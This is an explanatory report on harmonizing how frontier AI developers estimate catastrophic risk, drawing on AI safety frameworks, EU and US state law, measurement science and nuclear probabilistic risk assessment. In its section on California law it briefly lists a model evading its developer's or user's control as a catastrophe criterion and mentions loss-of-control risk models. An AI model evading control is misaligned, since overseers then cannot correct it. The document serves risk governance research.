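# Harmonized methods for estimating frontier AI risk across developers

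## Frontier AI risk estimates and why they cannot now be compared

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most of them publish how they assess the risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a crippling attack on a power grid. Each company uses its own method, so a regulator who reads two of these accounts cannot tell which company's model is more dangerous. Harmonization would mean making the companies estimate risk by common rules, which could range from shared definitions to an identical calculation. Its main promise is that a difference between two estimates should reflect a difference between the AI systems rather than the analysts. But common rules might only make everyone assume the same things. Nuclear engineers, climate scientists, chemical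 regulators and bank supervisors have all faced versions of this problem.

### The parts of a risk estimate

Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition from an international guide to safety standards. To quantify risk, an analyst builds a risk model, a structured account of how a hazard leads to harm.

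The analyst begins with a scenario. Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into water utilities and shut off the supply (all the numbers here are invented). The scenario needs a frequency, say 50 attempts a year. It then needs conditional probabilities, each of which takes for granted that the step before it succeeded. Say an attempt has a 0.25 chance of getting into the utility's network, an intruder who is inside has a 0.2 chance of reaching the control system, and the utility has a 0.4 chance of failing to contain an intruder who gets that far. Multiplied together these give 0.02, or one successful attack a year. Finally there is severity, say $30 million per successful attack. Expected harm is the product:

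50 attempts a year × 0.02 × $30 million = $30 million a year

An event tree sets out the same reasoning as branches. It starts from the initiating event and splits wherever things could go either way.

| How the attempt ends | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never gets into the network | 50 × 0.75 | 37.5 |
| Gets in, never reaches the controls | 50 × 0.25 × 0.8 | 10 |
| Reaches the controls, utility contains it | 50 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 1.5 |
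| Shuts off the supply | 50 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 1 |

The branches add up to the original 50, which is a useful check. The analyst can also use them to assign a loss to the lesser outcomes, which the simple product above leaves out.

In a fault tree, the analyst works in the other direction, starting from a failure and asking which smaller failures could produce it. For example, containment fails if nobody notices the intruder or if the manual override does not work (probability 0.2). Nobody notices only if the monitoring software and the staff on duty both miss the intruder (0.5 each). The analyst multiplies these two probabilities because both failures must happen, which gives 0.25. Where either failure is enough, the analyst subtracts the chance that neither happens from one, so the chance that containment fails is 1 − (0.75 × 0.8) = 0.4.

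*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers first used the two kinds of tree together on a large scale in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The general approach of breaking accidents into sequences of events with probabilities is called probabilistic risk assessment.

Expected harm is a crude summary of risk. One $30 million attack every year and one $30 billion attack every thousand years have the same expected annual harm, but few governments would treat them alike. For catastrophes, it matters a good deal whether an analyst reports the whole distribution of outcomes or only its average.

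### Uncertain numbers and uncertain structure

The 0.25 chance of getting into the network is an estimate. If a reasonable range is 0.1 to 0.4, expected harm runs from $12 million to $48 million a year. This is uncertainty about a parameter, and better data would narrow it.

Uncertainty about the structure of the risk model is harder to see. In the fault tree above, the software and the staff fail independently. Suppose instead that the staff look for intruders only when the software raises an alarm. Then they miss every intruder that the software misses, so the chance that nobody notices is 0.5 and containment fails with probability 0.6. Expected harm rises to $45 million, even though the analyst has not changed any of the component numbers.

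Suppose a more capable AI model raised the chance of a break-in from 0.25 to 0.375 and the original fault tree stayed the same. Expected harm would again be $45 million. So a reader who sees estimates of $30 million from one company and $45 million from another cannot tell whether the second company has a more dangerous AI model or just a different view of how control rooms work.

AI risk analysts face this problem too. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which model structure suits which class of AI risk. When groups model the same scenario with different structures, comparing their outputs is a further problem. Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. The number of possible connections between pairs of parameters grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters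 to 45 with ten. For catastrophic risks, experts disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers that go into them.

### Capability thresholds

Most large developers' published safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are simpler than the calculation above. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards under the developer's own framework. In the water example, it might concern the AI model's skill at breaking into networks. It would not cover how many criminals try, how well utilities defend themselves or what an outage costs. Jackson and colleagues therefore class capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks. The expected harm from two AI models that cross the same threshold could differ enormously if one company sells access only to vetted customers and the other lets anyone download the model.

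Once a model crosses such a threshold, developers also ask whether it is safe enough to deploy with its safeguards in place. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes this as a second kind of threshold in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). This threshold is closer to a risk estimate, but developers define it in words rather than numbers. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

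### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from those models' capabilities. They can show compliance by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these legal obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

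Signatories of the Code commit to modeling each systemic risk by specifying the pathways through which it might arise, and then to estimating the probability and severity of harm. They must use methods that are at least "state of the art" for both tasks. The Code's glossary defines that phrase broadly, as roughly the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice, and defines "best practice" as what providers themselves accept as best. It names no method. Jackson and colleagues could find no agreement on what the state of the art in AI risk modeling is, so the standard has little specific content for now.

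Signatories can also choose how to express their estimates. They may give a label such as "moderate", a matrix entry that pairs "unlikely" with high impact, or a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. One company could submit a label and another a percentage range, and both would comply. For the major listed risks, signatories must also define the tiers they use to judge acceptability in terms of capabilities, and may add risk estimates. Yet some provisions of the Code already depend on comparisons. For instance, a signatory need not give outside evaluators the usual access after release if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

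California's legislature was more exact about severity. Under Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of the listed things, according to the statute's text in the legal database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

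- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their own thresholds. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The statute does not prescribe a method for those assessments or assign a probability to "foreseeable and material", so a developer can comply without estimating a probability.

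New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. The law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the act has nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and the same duty to publish a framework, and that developers again set their own thresholds. The main difference for this report is that New York's Department of Financial Services will have a general power to make rules, which could lead to a common method. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

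In California, frontier models still do not have to meet any substantive safety standard before release (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A separate state law provides for government-credentialed auditors, but developers are not required to hire them.

### What developers publish

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the frameworks of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve cover safeguards on deployment, accountability and a process for updates, and eleven cover the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. The frameworks have less in common on measurement. Nine have capability thresholds and nine set out when they will run evaluations, but only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. Without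 this, a low score may just reflect inadequate testing. None of METR's nine common elements is an estimate of the probability of harm.

These counts also make the frameworks look more alike than they are, since two developers with a threshold for the same danger may have set it at different points. The table lists five developers' thresholds for biological and related weapons, as METR and the Frontier Model Forum reported them in 2025. Each threshold is one of several levels in that developer's framework.

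| Developer | Help that crosses the threshold | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, such weapons | The situation in 2023 |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
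| Meta | Spread of known medium-impact weapons to actors of low or moderate skill | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft | Meaningful help for experts with a novel threat, or for medium-skilled people with a known one | Current tools, including downloadable models |

The last column matters as much as the middle one. Suppose three AI models come out one after another and each adds $10 million a year of expected harm. The third model scores $30 million if it is measured against a fixed year before the first release, but only $10 million if it is measured against the models already on the market. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the second approach allows "risk creep", because every release can look minor while the total climbs. But a fixed baseline can hold back a careful developer while less careful ones continue.

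Smaller choices within the tests have similar effects. When OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model for dangerous capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, reasoning that a model that refuses a task may well be able to do it. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) regards this as a defensible choice about which error to prefer, but one presented as a technical choice. A model that completes 40 out of 100 dangerous tasks and refuses 30 would score 70 under OpenAI's rule and 40 if refusals counted as failures.

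METR singled out xAI and Magic for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers, but these benchmarks give test scores, not probabilities of harm. Microsoft deliberately uses qualitative thresholds to stay flexible while the field is young. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that risk estimates for frontier AI are more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering, and that the numbers that do exist often come from consulting experts rather than from historical data. Practice had changed little by September 2026, when Jackson and colleagues sorted it into capability tests, qualitative safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and scattered quantitative studies. Outside researchers have begun to propose full quantitative risk models, but developers have no common model to report against.

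### The arguments for and against a common method

Regulators and developers both need to compare risk estimates. California's legislature found that developers' reporting was not consistent enough and called for "standardized, and objective reporting", but it prescribed no standard for the risk assessments themselves. Without one, a regulator cannot rank systems by risk or tell whether one company's safeguards reduce risk more than another's. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to reconsider their safeguards if a rival releases, or in Anthropic's case is about to develop, a comparably capable model without equivalent protections. Both also promise to stay more protective than that rival, but neither can show that it has kept this promise without a shared way to measure its own protections and its rival's. The Frontier Model Forum thinks that harmonizing practice across the industry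 would improve the choice of baseline.

The case for letting developers choose their own methods is that nobody yet knows which method is right. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the risk that governments will entrench ineffective policies by acting too early. California responded by letting companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence. A mandated method could also stop developers from finding a better one, and if it had a flaw, every company's estimate would share it. Martino Lena proposes that regulators list the judgments developers must disclose, without dictating how to make them. These are serious objections to prescribing a whole calculation while the structure of the risk models is still disputed. They are much weaker objections to agreeing on a baseline year or on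 how to score a refusal, because those are largely conventions, and developers could report their preferred figure alongside the standard one.

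## What comparability requires and what can be harmonized

Two risk estimates are comparable when a difference between them reflects a difference between the AI systems rather than between the analysts. Comparability is different from agreement among analysts and from accuracy, though it is easily confused with both.

### Agreement, accuracy and discrimination

A method for assessing an AI model is reproducible if two analysts who separately apply it to the same model arrive at roughly the same figure. The international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, defines reproducibility more exactly as the closeness of agreement between results that different operators obtain in different places, with different measuring systems, on the same or similar objects (JCGM, 2012). Reproducibility differs from accuracy, which is closeness to the true value. Two analysts who take the number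 of attacks from the same faulty database will get similar but inaccurate results.

A method discriminates if its output changes when the real risk changes. A thermometer stuck at 20°C gives reproducible readings, and accurate ones when the room is at 20°C, but it cannot show which of two rooms is warmer. A risk scale so coarse that it rated every frontier model "moderate" would have the same defect.

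Comparability requires reproducibility and discrimination, but not accuracy. If two bathroom scales both read 2 kg too high, two people can still find out who weighs more and by how much.

Metrologists use the word "comparable" more loosely. Under JCGM's definition, two results are comparable if both trace back to the same reference, so the distance to the Moon is comparable with the distance from Paris to London because both are in meters. AI developers would meet that standard if they all reported harm in dollars per year, but this would help only a little.

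The accountants' definition is closer to what a regulator of AI needs. *Comparability of disclosures* (2015), a staff paper for the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), quotes the board's principle that "Comparability is not uniformity". Its example is two airlines that both list "aircraft" among their assets. If one flies freight over long distances and the other flies passengers on short hops, their aircraft lose value at different rates. An investor needs both the common label and information about how the aircraft are used differently.

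### Ranking and level

Some decisions need only a ranking. For example, a regulator may want to know which of two models is more dangerous, or a developer may want to know which safeguard to build first. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different figures for annual damage and still rank safeguards in the same order, which they consider a good sign.

Other decisions depend on the level of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable estimated risk. In US aviation, for instance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Knowing that one aircraft is safer than another does not show that either meets this limit.

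Koessler and colleagues thought AI risk estimates were too unreliable for companies to base decisions on such limits alone. They recommended that companies use the limits mainly to set capability thresholds, by working out the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit. An error in the estimated level of risk still matters, because a company that underestimates risk tenfold will set its capability threshold too high.

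### The layers of a common method

Developers could share anything from a vocabulary to a complete calculation. In the earlier example of attacks on water utilities, the first analyst estimated $30 million of expected harm a year. Suppose a second analyst assesses the same AI model and reports $2.16 billion. The table lists the layers of agreement from loosest to tightest, then a review of the finished work. At each step, the second analyst adopts the first analyst's choice (the numbers are again invented).

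| Layer made common | Why the second estimate was higher | Second estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and units | It covered two years of harm, not one | $1.08 billion |
| Scope and scenarios | It included attacks by governments, which doubled the harm | $540 million |
| Input data | The incident database listed 100 attempts a year, not 50 | $270 million |
| Elicitation procedure | The analyst asked experts for a cautious figure instead of a best guess, and got a 0.375 chance of a break-in, not 0.25 | $180 million |
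| Model structure | Staff looked for intruders only after a software alarm, so containment failed with probability 0.6, not 0.4 | $120 million |
| Parameter values | Each successful attack cost $60 million, not $30 million | $60 million |
| Quality review | The analyst had counted every attack twice by mistake | $30 million |

The gap would also have closed completely if the first analyst had adopted the second one's choices. Both would then have reported $1.08 billion after the review. So the analysts' agreement is not evidence that their figure is right.

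Common terms and units remove differences that are purely conventional, and have no drawbacks. A common scope can remove much larger differences, but anything it leaves out will be missing from every developer's estimate. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Lower bounds can still help a developer choose between safeguards, but they are poorly suited to showing that risk is below a limit.

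A common elicitation procedure removes differences in how analysts question experts, but two panels that follow it can still disagree because their experts may hold different beliefs.

Developers could also share parts of a risk model's structure. For cybersecurity, Jackson and colleagues suggest starting from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, but they know of no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control.

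Quality reviewers look for mistakes and departures from the rules, which can make two estimates differ even when the rules are identical. Review differs from other measures because reviewers do not have to prescribe any value.

Harmonizing parameter values takes the most care. The number of criminals who attack water utilities and the cost of an outage are mostly independent of the AI system being assessed, so developers can use the same figures for them without hiding much about their own systems. But how much an AI model helps an intruder, and how many intruders can get hold of it, depend on the system. Using common values for these would make the estimates more reproducible only by removing their ability to distinguish between systems.

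*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes a multiplier for how a developer releases its model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because anyone can copy such a model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. A common method that fixed the multiplier at 1 for everyone would leave one of the main differences between developers out of the risk estimates. Developers could instead share a procedure for measuring the multiplier.

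### Shared error and separate error

A little algebra shows why harmonization can help comparisons and do nothing for limits. Risk estimates tend to be wrong by a factor, such as three times too high or ten times too low, so it is natural to work with logarithms:

log estimate = log true risk + c + e

Here c is the error that all the analysts share because they use the same data, figures or method, and e is the analyst's own error. Suppose that both average zero and are independent, with variances σ_c² and σ_e², and that different analysts' own errors are independent of each other. Now let one analyst assess system A and another assess system B, and subtract:

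log estimate A − log estimate B = (log true risk A − log true risk B) + (e_A − e_B)

The shared error c cancels in the comparison, which therefore has an error variance of 2σ_e² however large c is. But a regulator who checks a single estimate against a limit faces both errors, with a variance of σ_c² + σ_e².

Measurement scientists know this result well. JCGM notes that the uncertainty of a difference between two measurements is smaller when their errors are positively correlated. Analytical chemists split error more finely, into a "ladder" that Hund, Massart and Smeyers-Verbeke (2001), in *Operational definitions of uncertainty*, write as a sum:

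result = true value + method bias + laboratory bias + run error + repeatability error

When every laboratory uses the same method, the method's bias corresponds to c, and the other errors make up e. Averaging measurements from more laboratories reduces the laboratory error but not the method bias.

If developers who had each chosen their own attack frequency agree to use one figure, any error in that figure moves from e to c. For example, if σ_c² is 0.09 and σ_e² is 0.25 beforehand, in base-10 logarithms, one standard deviation of error is a factor of 3.8 for a single estimate and 5.1 for a comparison of two. If using common figures moves 0.24 from σ_e² to σ_c², the factor stays at 3.8 for a single estimate but falls to 1.4 for a comparison.

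If errors are normally distributed and one system is three times as risky as the other, the chance of ranking the two correctly rises from 75 percent to more than 99.9 percent. But the regulator is no better at telling whether either system's risk is below a limit.

This calculation assumes that the common figure is about as good as a typical analyst's own. A team that spent a year researching one number might well do better, and then the level would improve too. A figure that developers bargained over, or that nobody had updated for years, could make the level worse even as the comparisons improved.

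Medical laboratories have met both problems. Thienpont, Van Uytfanghe and colleagues (2014), in *Progress Report of the IFCC Committee for Standardization of Thyroid Function Tests*, compared 13 commercial tests for the hormone free thyroxine with a reference method. At middle concentrations every test read low, by a median of 24 percent, and at high concentrations the median shortfall was 37 percent. On one sample, two tests gave about 10.5 and 15.8 units. Both would have given about 19 if the manufacturers had recalibrated them to the reference. If the manufacturers had instead adjusted both tests to the average of their results, the tests would have agreed on about 13, which is further from the reference than the better test's original result.

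No reference method existed for another hormone, thyrotropin, so Thienpont and colleagues aligned the 14 available tests to a trimmed average of the tests' own results. This cut the typical spread between tests in the middle range from 9.1 to 5.9 percent, but it could not show that the average was correct. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk also lack a reference method to check them against.

### An example with two developers

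Suppose one developer keeps its model on its own servers and another releases open weights. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with each model, and each successful attack causes $20 million in harm. An attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding with the hosted model and a 3% chance with the open one. The true expected harm is $200 million a year for the hosted model and $600 million for the open one. The regulator's limit is $100 million a year, so both should fail.

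In the first case, the common method uses an attack frequency of 100 attempts a year, which is ten times too low. The estimates fall to $20 million and $60 million. The open model is still correctly estimated to be three times as risky, but both models now pass.

Even with the frequency corrected, leaving out a pathway can distort the comparison. Suppose that 0.0225 of the open model's 0.03 comes from criminals who download the weights and remove the safeguards, which they cannot do with the hosted model. A common scenario list written with hosted models in mind might omit this pathway. The open model's success probability would then fall to 0.0075 and its estimate to $150 million, making it look safer than the hosted model even though it is more dangerous.

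| Common method | Hosted model | Open model | Open ÷ hosted | Result against the $100 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | $200 million | $600 million | 3 | Both fail |
| Frequency ten times too low | $20 million | $60 million | 3 | Both pass |
| Open-weights pathway missing | $200 million | $150 million | 0.75 | Both fail |
| Both errors | $20 million | $15 million | 0.75 | Both pass |

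The missing pathway does not fit the formula above. All the analysts share the error, but it affects only one of the models, so it does not cancel out when the two are compared. If ten analysts applied this method to both models, all ten would get the ranking wrong.

Chemists have a similar problem when other substances in a sample disturb the measurement. *Towards a unified model of errors in analytical measurement* (2000) treats this variability separately from the ladder of errors. In the formula, it would be an extra term for each system, and the comparison would be wrong by the difference between the two systems' terms.

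A missing pathway can also distort a comparison when it adds the same amount of harm for both systems. If the method omitted $150 million of harm from each, the estimates would be $50 million and $450 million. The ranking and the $400 million gap would be correct, but the open model would appear nine times as risky instead of three times. Ratios are preserved only when the bias multiplies every result by the same factor. Hund and colleagues distinguish this proportional bias from constant bias, which adds the same amount to every result.

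A shared error matters more when the estimates are close to the limit. In their model of cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues scale every dollar figure to one estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage, $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimate that public access to a highly capable model would add $67.9 billion a year in harm, far above their reference level of $1 billion. At the bottom of the interval, the added harm would be about $13.6 billion, still above that level. For access restricted to trusted customers, the estimate is close enough to $1 billion that they consider the comparison sensitive to the estimate of worldwide damage.

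### Do uniform assumptions make estimates comparable?

The case against relying on uniform assumptions runs as follows:

1. Estimates are comparable only if real differences between the systems show up in them.
2. Common assumptions bring analysts into agreement whether or not the assumptions fit the systems.
3. Some of these assumptions concern things on which the systems differ, such as who can obtain the model.
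4. A common assumption about such a thing can hide a real difference or create a false one.
5. So agreement under common assumptions does not show that the estimates are comparable.

This argument seems right, but how much it rules out depends on how many assumptions are about the systems rather than the world around them. The line between the two is not fixed. Attack frequency depends on how many criminals there are, but Anterola and colleagues point out that once AI agents can carry out attacks on their own, it may also depend on what the AI can do. Using the same frequency for every model would then hide a difference between more and less capable models. A model with open weights might also attract more attackers than a hosted one.

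Supporters of a common method can accept all this and reply that a shared error is at least visible and correctable. If every developer uses the same published attack frequency, any critic can challenge it. If it proves ten times too low, the regulator can multiply every estimate by ten, including the old ones. If each developer had picked its own figure, the regulator would have to find and correct each one separately, and some might be in unpublished spreadsheets. Jackson and colleagues favor a system that records each assumption with its evidence and the analysts' confidence in it, so that whoever maintains the risk model can see which assumptions new evidence undermines.

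The reply works well for a published number that later data can check, but it is weaker where such data are missing. The makers of the free thyroxine tests could correct their shared error because they had a reference method. Nobody has a record of AI-enabled catastrophes to compare with the estimates, so a published assumption can be wrong for years without anyone knowing. A common figure also removes one of the few available warnings, which is a difference between developers' assumptions. If one developer assumes 100 attacks a year and another assumes 1,000, somebody will probably ask why they differ.

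The reply is weakest for missing pathways. A pathway that nobody thought of is not on any list of assumptions, and no single multiplier can correct the estimates afterwards. In the example, the open model's estimate had to be multiplied by four, while the hosted model's needed no change. A common set of scenarios should therefore probably be a minimum, and each developer should have to add the pathways created by how it releases its model. Analysts would agree less often on those additions, but leaving them out could reverse the ranking.

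## Consensus standards and peer review in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have estimated the probability of reactor accidents for half a century, and since 2002 American plant owners have had a written standard for doing so. The standard leaves most of the calculation to the analyst. Owners share definitions, a list of what an analysis should contain and a system for reviewing the finished work, but few of the numbers. Their experience is therefore a guide to how comparable risk estimates can be when analysts share only these looser parts of a method.

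### From one study to a common standard

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, often known by its report number, WASH-1400, was the first PRA of whole nuclear plants. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that analyzed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and extended the results to a hundred reactors. The team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

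Critics mostly attacked the study's numbers rather than its event trees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and that the stated margins of error were much too narrow. It also found the study very hard to follow and therefore hard for outsiders to check. But the group thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, operators at Three Mile Island failed to notice that a valve had stuck open, and part of the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, while Rasmussen's team had given more weight to small leaks and human error.

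The accident revived interest in PRA, and by the mid-1990s most American plants had one, built by whichever analysts the owner had hired. In 1995 the NRC issued a policy statement encouraging the use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the state of the art allowed. Owners increasingly used calculated risks to justify requests for license changes, so the NRC needed to know which calculations it could trust. Groups of reactor owners were already reviewing one another's PRAs. According to the NRC's *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2002), the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued the first standard on April 5, 2002. It covered accidents that begin inside a plant running at full power, except fires. ASME and the American Nuclear Society later issued a joint standard, whose 2009 edition also covers fires, floods,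 earthquakes and high winds.

The NRC published Regulatory Guide 1.200 instead of turning the standard into a regulation. The guide describes one way for an owner to show that a PRA is acceptable. The first version came out for trial use in February 2004. Revisions followed in January 2007, March 2009 and December 2020, according to the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*.

Owners of existing plants have mostly used the guide voluntarily, because they wanted something from the regulator. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* gives the example of permission to keep an emergency diesel generator out of service for longer. Holders of the newer combined licenses, which cover both construction and operation, are legally required to have a PRA. Every four years they must upgrade it to cover whatever the endorsed standards covered a year earlier, so their legal duty grows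 when the NRC endorses a wider standard.

### What the standard requires

Everyone who follows the standard calculates the same two quantities. Core damage frequency is the yearly rate of accidents in which the core overheats so badly that its contents, if they escaped, would harm people outside the plant. Large early release frequency is the yearly rate of accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive material before emergency services could protect people nearby. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3, 2020) treats these as stand-ins for the risks of delayed and early deaths, respectively.

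The calculation of core damage frequency has seven parts.

| Part of the PRA | What the analyst works out |
|---|---|
| Initiating events | What could upset the plant |
| Success criteria | How much equipment has to work to prevent core damage |
| Accident sequences | How events could unfold from the first upset, usually as event trees |
| Systems analysis | Which combinations of failures would disable a system, usually as fault trees |
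| Parameter estimation | How often upsets happen and equipment fails |
| Human reliability | How likely operators are to make the errors that matter |
| Quantification | The total frequency, and which sequences contribute most |

For each part, the standard has a few high-level requirements, each stating an objective in general terms. Each high-level requirement has supporting requirements, which set the minimum an analyst must do to meet the objective. The requirements specify what a PRA must contain but mostly don't specify how to compute it, so two owners can use different methods to estimate operator errors, for instance, and both comply.

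The standard also uses capability categories to grade how deeply an analyst has met each requirement. The grade depends on how detailed and realistic the PRA is, and how far the analyst used the plant's own records instead of industry averages. Category I is the minimum. Category II is current good practice, and the NRC expects it to be enough for most purposes. The 2022 edition removed Category III, as the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard* (2024) reports.

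One PRA can be in Category II for some requirements and Category I for others. Whether that is acceptable depends on the decision the PRA will support. Some decisions require more than good practice. For example, analysts do not normally model pipe failures, but an owner who wants to change how it inspects pipes has to include them.

### One requirement from standard to closure

Among other requirements, analysts must define component boundaries, which means stating what counts as part of a pump or a valve. The following example applies this requirement to an invented plant.

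The owner takes a pump's failure rate from an industry database, which lists it as 2 failures to start in 1,000. The database counts the circuit breaker that powers the pump as part of the pump. The owner's fault tree has a separate entry for the breaker, which fails 1 time in 1,000. The analyst has therefore counted the breaker twice, and the pump appears to fail about 3 times in 1,000. The plant has two of these pumps and needs only one. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 4 in a million, but the PRA's estimate is 9 in a million, more than double, because the database and the fault tree define "pump" slightly differently.

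A peer review team could find this by comparing the database's definitions with the fault tree. The reviewers should have experience doing this kind of analysis, not just reviewing it, and they should know the plant's design. Ideally, neither the reviewers nor their direct supervisors have worked on or supervised the part under review. The team also walks through the plant to check that the PRA matches it, particularly for hazards such as fire and flooding, where the position of equipment matters.

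The team's conclusion depends on how widespread the mistake is. The team would still count the requirement as met if the owner got the boundary wrong for one type of pump and right nearly everywhere else, but would count it as not met if the owner had not defined boundaries anywhere. In both cases, the team records the mistake as a finding, with an assessment of how much it affects the results, and the owner has to deal with it.

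The owner then deletes the duplicate breaker, looks for the same problem in other components and recalculates. An independent team can check the repair and close the finding. If the team follows a process that the NRC has endorsed, such as the one in the industry guidance NEI 17-07, the NRC's own review should go faster. An owner can leave a finding open, but must then assess and document its effect on each application that uses the PRA. If the owner adopts a substantially different method for the repair, the change may count as an upgrade, which needs a new peer review.

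Peer review has removed the mistake, but the result still depends on which database the owner chose. The chance of losing both pumps is 4 in a million because the owner's database gives a failure rate of 2 in 1,000. If the owner of an identical plant chose another respectable database with a rate of 4 in 1,000, that PRA could pass the same review with a result of 16 in a million.

### Why meeting the standard is not enough

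Peer review lets NRC staff concentrate on key assumptions and on the problems that reviewers found, instead of examining the whole PRA in depth. The NRC endorses the standard with exceptions and clarifications. It also added a condition, missing from ASME's own principles for a standard, that reviewers be knowledgeable, independent and free of conflicts of interest.

The NRC's outside advisers had warned early on against relying too heavily on the standard. In July 2000, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed a late draft in a letter, *Proposed Final ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2000). ASME is best known for design standards, such as those for boilers and pressure vessels. The committee said the PRA standard was nothing like these, since PRAs of widely varying quality could meet it. In its view, an owner could not validly argue that meeting the standard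 was enough for the NRC to accept a PRA, and staff would still have to judge each one case by case.

The committee did not think a stricter standard would solve the problem, because the quality a PRA needs depends on the decision it supports and is very hard to define in advance. If a decision would be the same whether or not operators could restore a failed system, a PRA that ignores such repairs is no worse for that decision. The committee expected the standard to help more modestly, by giving everyone a common language and exposing the weak parts of a PRA early.

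The present system partly addresses this concern. Peer reviewers judge whether the methods are adequate, and the NRC still looks at the assumptions that matter for each application. But "acceptable" means good enough for a particular use. Two acceptable PRAs may have been built for different uses, at different depths and from different data, so a regulator cannot rank two plants just because both of their PRAs passed. The same would be true of AI developers certified as complying with a similar standard.

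Reviewers also check a plant's results against those of similar plants. This is a good way to catch blunders, but it will not reveal an error that the whole industry shares.

### How far results still depend on the analyst

A good way to test comparability is to compare different analysts' assessments of the same reactor design. Several countries have assessed the EPR, a large Franco-German pressurized water reactor. Regulators from France, Finland, Britain, the United States and China supported *Limited Comparison of EPR Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2017), a report from MDEP, a multinational program for sharing design reviews.

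Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK (2014), had presented findings on one type of accident, a medium-sized break in the pipes that carry cooling water. The accident scenarios, which are often harder to agree on than the input data, were similar in all the PRAs, and so was the probability of core damage after a break. But the assumed frequency of a break differed significantly because the British and American PRAs relied on an American study, and the French and Finnish ones on studies from France and Germany. Core damage frequency is the frequency of a break multiplied by the probability of core damage after it, so agreement on the probability alone did not make the results comparable.

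The British PRA also differed from the others in structure, because it modeled the plant's need for a backup cooling method differently. STUK suspected that modeling assumptions and calculations of heat and water flow caused the difference.

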